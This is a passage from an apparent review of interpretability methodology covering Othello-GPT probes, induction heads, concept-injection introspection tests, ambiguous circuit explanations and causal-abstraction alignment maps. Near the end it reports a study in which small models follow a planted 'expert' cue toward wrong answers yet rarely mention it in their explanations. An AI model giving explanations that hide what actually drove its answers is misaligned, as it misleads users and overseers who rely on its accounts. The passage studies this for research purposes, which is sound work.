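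Other researchers have repeated the probing on larger models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and conclude that all of them learned the layout of the board. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but better probing results do not show that these models use what they learned about the board.

### One model of the board or many local rules?

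Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, Othello-GPT sometimes had all the legal moves correct at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. This became more common towards the end of the game. If the model always worked out the board and then found the legal moves, the board should be complete first. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model therefore seems to use the board even in the endgame, but also to have simpler ways of finding some legal moves.

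Othello-GPT also can't update the board one move at a time as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would need one layer per move, up to 60, and the model has eight. One alternative is to combine many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For instance, researchers have found a neuron that is active when somebody has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the model towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often but not always right, because playing A4 captures the discs next to it only if the line ends in another disc of the same player.

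In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

A tree might fit a neuron well without showing what the neuron does, so Singh and colleagues also ablated neurons. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one pattern and measured how much the move's probability fell. As a matched control, they ablated the same neurons in positions where only the other pattern made the move legal. If the neurons just favoured that square,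 the ablation should have lowered the move's probability by as much in both cases.

| Result for the 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4 | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases where it fell below 1 per cent of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Share of cases where it fell below 10 per cent of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |

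The neurons clearly respond to particular patterns, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. On average, the move's probability fell only twice as much for the matching pattern, but near-total failures were ten times as common. Even with the matching pattern, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other components must also contribute to it.

Local rules are compatible with a representation of the board. Most of them take the state of particular squares as input, so they help explain how the model uses the board. They are evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT has learned a single rule for trapping discs and applies it everywhere. Local rules may not be the whole explanation, since Singh and colleagues cite a study by Maar (2025) of circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit such rules.

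### Testing Othello-GPT without editing it

The claim that Othello-GPT relies on the board also implies that, in its ordinary behaviour, the model should allow the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested both of Li and colleagues' models this way. The model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games failed to treat most such pairs of openings as equivalent. The two models had looked similar on earlier tests.

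The paper also forced the models to continue from moves they had not chosen. The model trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship model failed immediately. These tests involve no edits, so an inactive pathway cannot explain the results. They support the claim for the first model, but for the championship model they favour the rival explanation that it relies heavily on familiar sequences. Li and colleagues' probes read about 90 per cent of the board's squares correctly from the championship model, which evidently was not enough to show that it had a coherent model of the game.

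Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the models further on a few examples, and checked whether games that reached the same board received the same answer. A transformer (the type of network used for Othello-GPT) scored 0.703 out of a perfect 1 if it had first been trained on Othello, and 0.708 if it had started from random weights. Training on Othello also made it worse at distinguishing different boards, lowering its score from 0.843 to 0.624.

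Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group together boards with the same legal moves. When they trained Mamba models, another type of network, to write out the board, the models often produced the wrong board but one with the right set of legal moves. This is evidence against the broader claim that learning to predict moves makes the board the basis of whatever the model learns next. It is consistent with the probing results, since a network can represent the whole board and still learn a new task from something else.

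A newer claim, that Othello-GPT represents the rules themselves, has met fewer tests. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation. One kind is playing on an occupied square. Except on the four centre squares, such a move repeats a token already in the list of moves, so a probe could detect the repetition without the model representing any rule. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so this claim is roughly where the claim about the board was before the first interventions.

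### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Language models usually predict tokens late in a passage better than early ones, because they have more text to go on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls this improvement in-context learning and measures it as the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the loss is 0.4 lower at the 500th token, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability there as at the 50th.

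An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token information about the token before it, so the first "sat" carries the information that it follows "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token that followed the first one, "sat", and raises its probability. Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, so familiar phrases could not explain the behaviour.

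"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" mainly argues for a much broader claim, that induction heads, or heads that work similarly, may produce most in-context learning even in large models. The evidence comes from 34 models and more than 50,000 head ablations.

Part of the evidence is that models with more than one layer acquire most of their in-context learning during a short period early in training, the same period in which induction heads form. Many other things could have developed at the same time, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to alter whether and when the heads could form. The improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. This makes a coincidence unlikely, but the new architecture might also have helped some other mechanism that requires heads in different layers to work together.

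They then removed induction heads from trained small models, which greatly reduced in-context learning. If another mechanism that developed at the same time were responsible, in-context learning would have survived the removal. For the smallest models, they also used the weights to explain how the heads work.

The remaining evidence is about how far the result generalises. Some heads that copy repeated tokens also take part in more abstract tasks, where the earlier text is similar but not identical. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but does not show how much of in-context learning they account for. Olsson and colleagues also found that many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, and consider a shared mechanism the simplest explanation. This is weaker evidence, because larger models could gradually rely more on other components without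 those measurements changing suddenly.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. The table shows how strong their best argument is in each case, and whether that argument rests on interventions or only on correlations.

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
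| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium", which may be generous. The evidence is mainly that several things change together, so a single unknown cause could explain much of it, and they accept that it could be confounded. Six arguments provide weaker support than six independent tests if most of the arguments fail to rule out the same rival explanation.

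*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later carried out the ablation with a better control. It gave three models artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. It set the output of every induction head to zero and, in a separate test, did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other heads. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. Removing the random heads did little or no harm, so the number of heads removed cannot explain the effect.

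A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without the induction heads the study had identified, but it stayed above chance. Other heads may have compensated, the search may have missed some induction heads, or the larger model may have another way of doing the task. Under any of these explanations, those heads were not the only components that could do the task.

The study also can't show what share of in-context learning depends on these heads in ordinary text, because it used artificial sequences with recurring patterns, which induction heads handle best. The term "in-context learning" also has more than one meaning. Many researchers use it for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, such as translating after seeing three translated sentences. Olsson and colleagues use it for the improvement in loss, which they chose because it is more general, though they say it fails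 to isolate specific behaviours. An ablation could reduce the improvement in loss much more than the ability to learn a task from examples, or the reverse.

### Can a model notice an injected concept?

A model that says it is thinking about bread may only be imitating how people talk about their thoughts. Normally nobody can check, because the right answer is unknown. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by creating the state that the model has to report. The researcher tells the model that a concept might be added to its activations, adds the direction for one, as in steering, and asks whether the model notices anything.

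In the paper's main example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detects an injected concept and identifies it as "all caps". The paper claims only that models sometimes succeed, and reports that some other models succeed less often than Opus 4.1.

A detection rate means little by itself, because the model might say yes just as often without an injection. The experiment therefore includes control trials without one, which can rule out a general tendency to claim to notice injected thoughts.

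Steering could also explain the model's reports. Adding the direction for bread makes a model likely to mention bread, and it might then read what it has written and infer that somebody injected the concept. According to the paper, however, the model reports an injected thought immediately, before it has named the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from that word.

An injection may still just make the model more likely to say yes. Control trials cannot rule this out because they contain no injection. A better control is to inject the concept and ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is no, such as whether Paris is in Japan. The model may also detect only that its activations are unusual, with steering then supplying the concept's name. Injecting a random direction of the same length would help test this. The table shows the expected answers under each explanation.

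| Test | The model recognises the concept | Injection makes it say yes | It detects a disturbance, and steering supplies the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | No | No | No |
| Concept injected | Yes, with the right name | Yes, with the right name | Yes, with the right name |
| Concept injected, but the question is whether Paris is in Japan | No | Yes | No |
| Random direction injected | No | Yes | Yes |

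A model that detects only a disturbance is still responding to something about its own activations, so whether this counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. The paper says it is not obvious how philosophical definitions of introspection apply to mechanisms in a language model. It also warns that Claude may be embellishing when it describes an injected thought as "overly intense". The evidence is therefore much more informative about whether the model can detect and name the concept than about whether its descriptions of the experience are accurate.

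*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, measures detection and naming separately. Its prompt tells the model that half of the trials are controls, so a model that always says yes would be right only half the time. Another language model judges whether each answer reports an injected thought and whether it also names the right concept. In a separate test, the tested model has to name a concept, and the judge checks whether it is the right one. If a model can usually name the concept when forced to but rarely reports an injection, then steering is enough to produce the name, and a correct name adds little evidence of detection.

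The prompt mentions injected thoughts, which may encourage the model to report them. That can't explain a difference between injection and control trials, because both use the same prompt. But success would still only show that the model can report states a researcher has created, often by a much cruder change than any that occurs in normal use. A model might detect these states without being able to report what it ordinarily computes.

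### How do the three claims compare?

The strongest support for the claim about Othello-GPT came from the edits to the board. The claim predicted a particular set of legal moves after each edit, and very few rival explanations would predict the same set. The claim about induction heads predicts only that a model will get worse when they are ablated, which many kinds of damage would cause. The comparison with random heads was therefore essential, whereas the Othello edits depended less on a control. In the injection experiments, most of the support comes from the control trials and the order of the model's words.

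Later research overturned Li and colleagues' conclusion that the board representation is non-linear, but strengthened the evidence that the representation exists. It also narrowed the claim. The model trained on random games represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, but it also relies on many local rules, and the model trained on championship games is much less coherent. The claim about induction heads is well supported for small models, and the later ablation extends some of that support to larger ones. The claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models remains a hypothesis.

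Researchers can check Othello-GPT against the real board after any sequence of moves, even when they have not altered its activations, but in concept injection they know the right answer only because they injected the concept. To find out whether a model can report its ordinary states, they would need another way to identify those states, such as a probe or a labelled feature, and would first have to rule out rival explanations of that measurement.

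## Can several methods agree and all be wrong?

Several methods can agree on a wrong answer if they share a false assumption, or if researchers use one of them to choose what the others will test. Even sound, independent methods can agree on a result that fits more than one explanation, and then their agreement doesn't show which explanation is true.

### Agreement that is not independent

Suppose 20 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small contribute to a task. A researcher ablates each head in turn and finds only 14 of them, because other heads compensate when any of the other six is ablated. The researcher then tests those 14 heads with activation patching, and all of them pass. The two methods agree on the 14 heads, but the researcher never applied the second method to the six missing ones. Patching all 144 heads would have been a better test, because it could have contradicted the ablation results.

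Methods can also share an assumption about how a network represents things. Suppose that, as in the Othello example, a network uses separate directions to represent whose turn it is and whether a disc belongs to that player, so a linear probe can't read the disc's colour. If all four combinations are equally common, black and white discs have exactly the same average activation, and comparing the averages wouldn't reveal the colour either.

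Researchers often compute a steering direction by subtracting one average from another, and here the result would be zero. Amnesic probing with a linear probe would find nothing to delete. All three methods would suggest that the network has no information about colour, although its activations contain it.

Shared data can have the same effect. *Position* points out that if changes in sentiment always come with changes in topic, a method that learns from those changes will not separate the two. A second method applied to the same examples would probably make the same mistake, so its agreement would add little evidence.

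### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether measurements agree because they measure the same thing or because they use the same method. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and arranges all the correlations in a matrix. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.

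For example, suppose a psychologist measures how talkative and how punctual people are, using both a questionnaire and ratings by their friends. The two measures of talkativeness agree moderately, with a correlation of 0.5, but the questionnaire answers about talkativeness and punctuality have a correlation of 0.7. The two traits have no obvious connection, so the answers may depend more on how much people want to make a good impression than on either trait.

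Interpretability researchers can make the same comparison with circuits, using the Jaccard overlap instead of a correlation:

overlap = components in both circuits / components in at least one of them

Suppose patching identifies 26 heads as involved in completing sentences with the right name, and an analysis of the model's weights identifies 24, of which 20 are the same. The two methods pick 30 different heads between them, so the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67. These numbers and those in the table below are invented. If the second method had picked 24 of the model's 144 heads at random, it would have found about four of the 26, and the overlap would have been about 0.1.

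However, the two methods could agree more than chance predicts because both pick the same prominent heads whatever the task. To check this, the researcher also uses both methods to find a circuit for another task. The table shows three possible patterns of results.

| Circuits compared | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Different tasks, same method | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
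| Different tasks, different methods | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

In pattern 1, the choice of heads depends mainly on the task, as the researcher hoped. In pattern 3, it depends mainly on the method. Pattern 2 is easy to mistake for pattern 1 because the two methods agree just as well about the original task, but in pattern 2 they find much the same heads for both tasks. These may be general-purpose heads that the model needs for almost everything, or both methods may be biased towards them.

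The second task should be fairly similar to the first. If the researcher compares completing a name with doing arithmetic, low overlap is not very informative, because the two tasks would probably use different heads anyway. A task that also requires the model to keep track of people in a sentence would be a better choice.

The matrix can't reveal an assumption that distorts every method's results in the same way within each task. For example, if both methods miss heads that have backups, they could produce pattern 1 and still leave out important parts of both circuits.

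### When the evidence fits several explanations

*Position* gives the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Someone could look at them, weigh them and pick them up without noticing any difference. These tests all work properly and their results agree, but they can't show which filing is the magnet, whereas bringing another magnet near them would.

Identifiability, a term from statistics, means that the available evidence fits only one explanation of the kind sought. If someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10, the numbers are not identifiable, and measuring the sum more precisely won't help. Knowing the difference between them as well would determine both numbers.

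*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a very small network with the same problem. Its input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Either unit alone is enough to produce the right output. The table compares the network's output with the output each possible circuit predicts when every unit outside that circuit is fixed at 0.

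| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the researcher tests only whether a circuit reproduces the network's ordinary output, then unit A alone, unit B alone, and the two together all get a perfect score. Two automatic methods that look for the smallest faithful circuit and examine A first would both choose A every time. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn rules out the single-unit circuits, leaving only the circuit with both units.

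### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this ambiguity is in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or". A label had to match the unit's activations, given the labels of the units that feed into it. They could label each circuit in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 labelled circuits.

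Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for units that might carry out the steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a predicted result. After a researcher patches the units for one step, the network's output should match what the algorithm gives after the same change to that step. Both algorithms passed every test, and the researchers found 159 different ways to match them to the network.

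The ambiguity increased in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four operations.

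These totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In another of their networks, one unit has a low value if both inputs are 1, a high value if neither is, and a value in between otherwise. The unit appears to compute "not both" if a researcher separates low values from high ones at −0.003, and "neither" if the cutoff is 0.321. These labels conflict only because the study allows each unit just two values, and a label with three values could cover both. Two of the algorithms that fit this network also use the same units for the same distinctions, and differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false.

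However, the 85 circuits differ in which units or connections they include, so not all of the ambiguity comes from labelling. A perfect score gives no reason to prefer one circuit over another.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The ambiguity can therefore occur with more complex data, but those layers had at most three units each, so the result is weak evidence about how many circuits would fit a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale needs to show why.

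### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interchange interventions are the main test in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a complicated network works. Geiger et al. (2025) use the theory to describe patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in common terms, so a weakness in it could affect many methods.

To apply the test, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues criticised, learns a linear map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* presents this method, which replaces a brute-force search over possible alignments with gradient descent, improving the map in small steps. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy,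 the proportion of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes trivial if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Under fairly mild conditions, such a map can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a map can recover the whole input from any layer. Another is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer itself and choose an activation that produces this answer, while the researcher credits that computation to the network.

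The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found the same problem experimentally in networks that don't. They used sentences like those in the indirect-object task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the two names. With a flexible non-linear map, they fitted the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models were untrained, so perfect accuracy on this test is not evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

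The result resembles Hewitt and Liang's finding that a large probe can learn random tags. A map trained to make interventions succeed can learn the task, just as a probe can. Researchers had hoped that interventions would avoid this problem, because they test what an activation does as well as what it contains.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again, because a network with random weights can now fail it. In the model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task and approached 100 per cent only after full training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. The restriction also assumes that the network represents the algorithm's variables linearly. If it doesn't, the researcher may reject the right algorithm.

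Testing a flexible map on new cases is another useful control. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on names outside its training data, its accuracy was low. The map had probably learned to manipulate particular names rather than a general relation between the network and the algorithm. Flexible maps are also limited in what they can fit in practice. In a separate task, none of their maps did better than about 50 per cent on an algorithm that begins by copying part of the input, which they attribute to the limited size of the map.

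*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead researchers by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper cautions that finding such a "parasite" does not mean the real feature is absent, since the network might represent it non-linearly.

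*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Suppose one researcher describes two activations by their values, *u* and *v*, and another by *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. Each can translate any intervention into the other's terms, and they will always predict the same output. They may still disagree about whether the network stores a variable in one activation or spreads it over both.

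### Which mistakes can further tests correct?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can fail. The table gives an example of each and what would help.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance or arbitrary settings | A feature appears in one training run and not in the next | More data, more runs and a correction for multiple tests |
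| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | A linear probe looks for black and white discs in Othello-GPT | A different kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Unit A and unit B each reproduce the small network's output | A test on which the explanations differ, if there is one |
| Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe's accuracy serves as evidence that the network uses a property | A measurement of what the claim is about, or a weaker claim |

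Repeating an experiment corrects only estimation error. A researcher with unlimited data would still have the other three problems, and would be more confident in the wrong conclusion. Further tests can reveal misspecification, because the errors will persist, but the researcher then has to think of a better kind of explanation. Controls such as randomised networks can expose many mismatches by showing that a high score does not require the mechanism in question.

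The remedy for non-identifiability depends on its cause. Probes and autoencoders are often ambiguous because many different models fit the same activations, and allowing only simpler models helps. With ablations and circuits, the ambiguity often arises because the network itself has several pathways that are each sufficient, so intervening in more ways helps. Asking fewer questions never helps rule out an explanation, because an explanation that is correct on every question in a set is also correct on any subset of them.

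### Observations, interventions and counterfactuals

Mismatches between claims and evidence are especially common when several methods agree, because the agreement can make a claim seem better supported than any one of the methods could make it. *Position* follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in arguing that observations, interventions and counterfactuals support different kinds of claim. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

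If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer. But the layer might not contribute to the refusal, since an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the refusal. A probe, a correlation and a labelled feature could all agree without ruling this out, because all three rely on observing the activations without changing them.

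If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses, the researcher can conclude that the change has this effect on the prompts tested. The model may still have other mechanisms for refusing, and the change may not work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal).

A counterfactual claim is about a particular case. Suppose a jailbreak worked, and a researcher claims that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. Even if the claim is true, the same change may not make the model refuse any other prompt.

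*Position* seems too pessimistic about specific edits when it calls counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same model with and without the edit, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. Claims about concepts are harder to test, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To test this, the researcher needs an edit that makes the model recognise the harm and changes nothing else. Finding that edit requires knowing how the model represents harm, which brings back the problem of identifiability.

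### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Realists about interpretability think a network carries out a particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can tell which one. If several explanations fit, a realist will look for an intervention that would distinguish them. This worked for units A and B, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which interventions will do so, especially if a backup pathway is active only on some inputs.

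Some explanations may also be impossible to tell apart by experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network were related this way, a realist would have to treat them as one explanation in two notations or accept that no experiment can decide between them.

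It may be easier to find out whether two models work the same way than how either of them works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for this that doesn't require researchers to state the interpretation. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if all of their possible implementations are equivalent. Researchers therefore don't have to choose between descriptions that differ only in wording, but the method doesn't show what the models are doing.

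Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. This works well against flexible alignment maps, because a map that does the task itself is usually more complicated than one that only reads the network's variables. It helps less with choosing between circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

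A more serious objection comes from the network with units A and B. Its two simplest faithful circuits are A alone and B alone. Swapping the units leaves the network unchanged, so nothing distinguishes the two circuits. Both are also incomplete, because the circuit that correctly predicts every intervention contains both units. A researcher who insisted on the smallest faithful circuit would have rejected the complete one.

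Pragmatists judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict and control a network, so they don't need it to be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues read part of Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search this way. An explanation that relies on a normally inactive pathway may still be useful to a researcher who wants to control the model rather than describe how it usually works.

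This standard is reasonable as long as the purpose is clear. Someone who only wants to predict the small network's output can safely believe that unit A produces it, but that belief would mislead someone who wants to prevent the network from ever outputting 1, because B will still produce a 1 after they remove A.

The purpose also has to include the conditions in which the explanation will be used. If researchers tested only familiar names, a flexible map fitted to a random Pythia model would count as a great success, because they could use it to make the model give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues' test with new names suggests that this control can disappear when the names change.

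## How is a series of tests planned and reported?

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by planning their tests together, before they see any results. The procedure has eight steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that a test could count against it.
2. List the rival explanations.
3. Write down what the claim and each rival predict.
4. Choose tests on which these predictions differ.
5. Build a matched control for each test.
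6. Fix where to intervene, what to measure and what will count as success.
7. Run the test once, on data held back for the purpose.
8. Report which explanations remain.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) illustrates every step. The study tests whether a model draws on what led it to an answer when it explains that answer. It is a preprint about four small models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, so it is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about language models in general.

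### The claim

Eftekharizadeh gave the models multiple-choice questions and put a cue before each one. The cue was a sentence stating that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a particular option, such as (C). That option was always wrong. The table shows how much the cue raised the share of questions on which the model chose that option, compared with the same 2,116 questions without the cue, and how many of the model's explanations mentioned the cue.

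| Model | Rise in choosing the named option (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 | 1.37% |

The cue clearly caused many of the answers, but the models rarely mentioned it. They might have mentioned it more often in longer explanations, since each explanation stopped after 48 tokens and a few ended just before naming the expert. When a model doesn't mention the cue, it may have made up a justification from the answer alone, or it may have used the cue without saying so, and the text might look the same either way.

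The claim therefore has to be about the model's activations. Suppose the cue named (C), and a researcher edits the activations as if the cue had named (D). If the model's explanation draws on its internal record of the cue, the explanation should shift towards what the model would have written had the cue named (D). It should also shift further than it does after a similar edit unrelated to the cue.

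In every condition, the prompt states that the model chose (C) and asks why, so an edit cannot affect the explanation by changing the answer. But the model sometimes has to justify an answer it would not have chosen. As Eftekharizadeh acknowledges, changing the cue from (C) to (D) also turns an expert who agrees with the answer into one who disagrees. Comparing cues that name (B) and (D) would avoid this, because both experts would disagree with the answer.

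Swapping the cue in the prompt slightly changes the model's predictions for the first word of the explanation, even though the answer stays the same. It is unclear whether this effect passes through the activations the model produced while computing its answer, or whether the model reads the cue again.

### Rivals and their predictions

Eftekharizadeh considers three signs that researchers often treat as evidence that a model uses something. Each sign has a rival explanation that predicts a particular result in a control experiment.

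| Favourable sign | Rival explanation | What the rival predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: a few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | These components matter for writing any text | Other components of similar general importance account for as much |
| Transport: copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | Any activations from another run would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue change it as much |
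| Recoverability: a direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named | The information is there but the explanation does not use it | Editing a direction without information about the cue has as much effect |

Eftekharizadeh first tried attribution on the choice of answer, where it ought to work. With an earlier version of the cue, 24 of the 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B accounted for 91 per cent of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but 1.85 on another, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had fixed beforehand.

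This control was weaker than the plan required because it did not match the components by general importance. The method can also miss real effects. When Eftekharizadeh scored the choice of answer over the whole sequence instead of at one position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, even though the cue certainly affects the answer. So a low ratio for the explanation is weak evidence that no small group of components carries the cue.

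The transport experiment measured effects on a scale where 1 is the change that swapping the cue in the prompt would produce. Activations from a run with the original cue moved the model's predictions by 0.194, and activations from a run with the other cue moved them by 0.189. Eftekharizadeh separates the part that both have in common from the part that depends on the cue:

general effect = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.192

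cue-specific effect = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Nearly all of the 0.194 effect, which would have looked substantial by itself, was independent of which cue the model had seen. It came from an alignment mistake that copied activations from the words of the cue onto other words. When Eftekharizadeh repeated the experiment with a neutral sentence of the same length as the cue, the cue-specific effect was −0.0009, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.020 to 0.011, so it could still be as much as about 2 per cent of the effect of a real swap.

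The main text describes the general effect in this corrected experiment as clearly different from zero, but the interval in the appendix includes zero. The general effect was clear only with a sham cue, in which the expert recommended an option that did not exist. It was ten times as large with this cue as with the neutral sentence, but still not specific to the cue.

### Fixing the rules in advance

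Both experiments used only development data, which researchers may use to build and revise their methods. Under the study's rules, only the third sign went on to the held-out test.

Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into 202 for development, 298 for a trial run of the finished method and 1,616 for the final test. A fixed calculation on each question's identifier determined its group, so nobody could move a convenient question into the test. The first version of the method looked for a single direction representing the cue. It failed on the development data because the cue could name any of up to seven options.

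The revised method treats an activation *h* as the sum of a part that depends on the question, a part *b* that depends on the option the cue names, and noise. Subtracting the activations for two cues on the same question removes the first part:

*h*(D) − *h*(C) = *b*(D) − *b*(C) + noise

Eftekharizadeh estimated *b* for each option from other questions and used *b*(D) − *b*(C) as the direction for changing the cue from (C) to (D). R² measures the quality of the fit. It is 1 if the estimates predict the differences on new questions perfectly and 0 if they do no better than predicting no difference.

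Eftekharizadeh chose the layer with the highest R² on the development data before looking at the effect of any edit. Choosing the layer where an edit worked best would have meant searching for a favourable result. One kind of edit erased the activation's component along the direction, and the other replaced that component with its value from the run with the other cue.

Each edit had two controls. The first was a random direction of matched geometry, drawn so that it tends to follow the directions in which the activations vary most. For the second, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which options the cues named, then fitted a direction to the same activations by the same procedure. This applies the idea behind Hewitt and Liang's random tags to an intervention.

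To pass, a result had to meet three conditions. The effect of the cue direction had to differ from zero, with 95 per cent confidence. The control had to reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of its 95 per cent interval. And the control's effect had to be within 0.10 of zero. The limit of one half is arbitrary, but Eftekharizadeh fixed it beforehand and so could not adjust it to suit the result. The third condition was far too easy to meet, because the largest effect of any cue direction was 0.0028. A control could have had an effect 30 times as large and still met it.

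### The held-out test

The table shows the results of the final test. The effects are percentages of the change that swapping the cue in the prompt would produce.

| Model | R² | Erasing | Replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.02 | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | A tiny effect from replacing, which failed the test |
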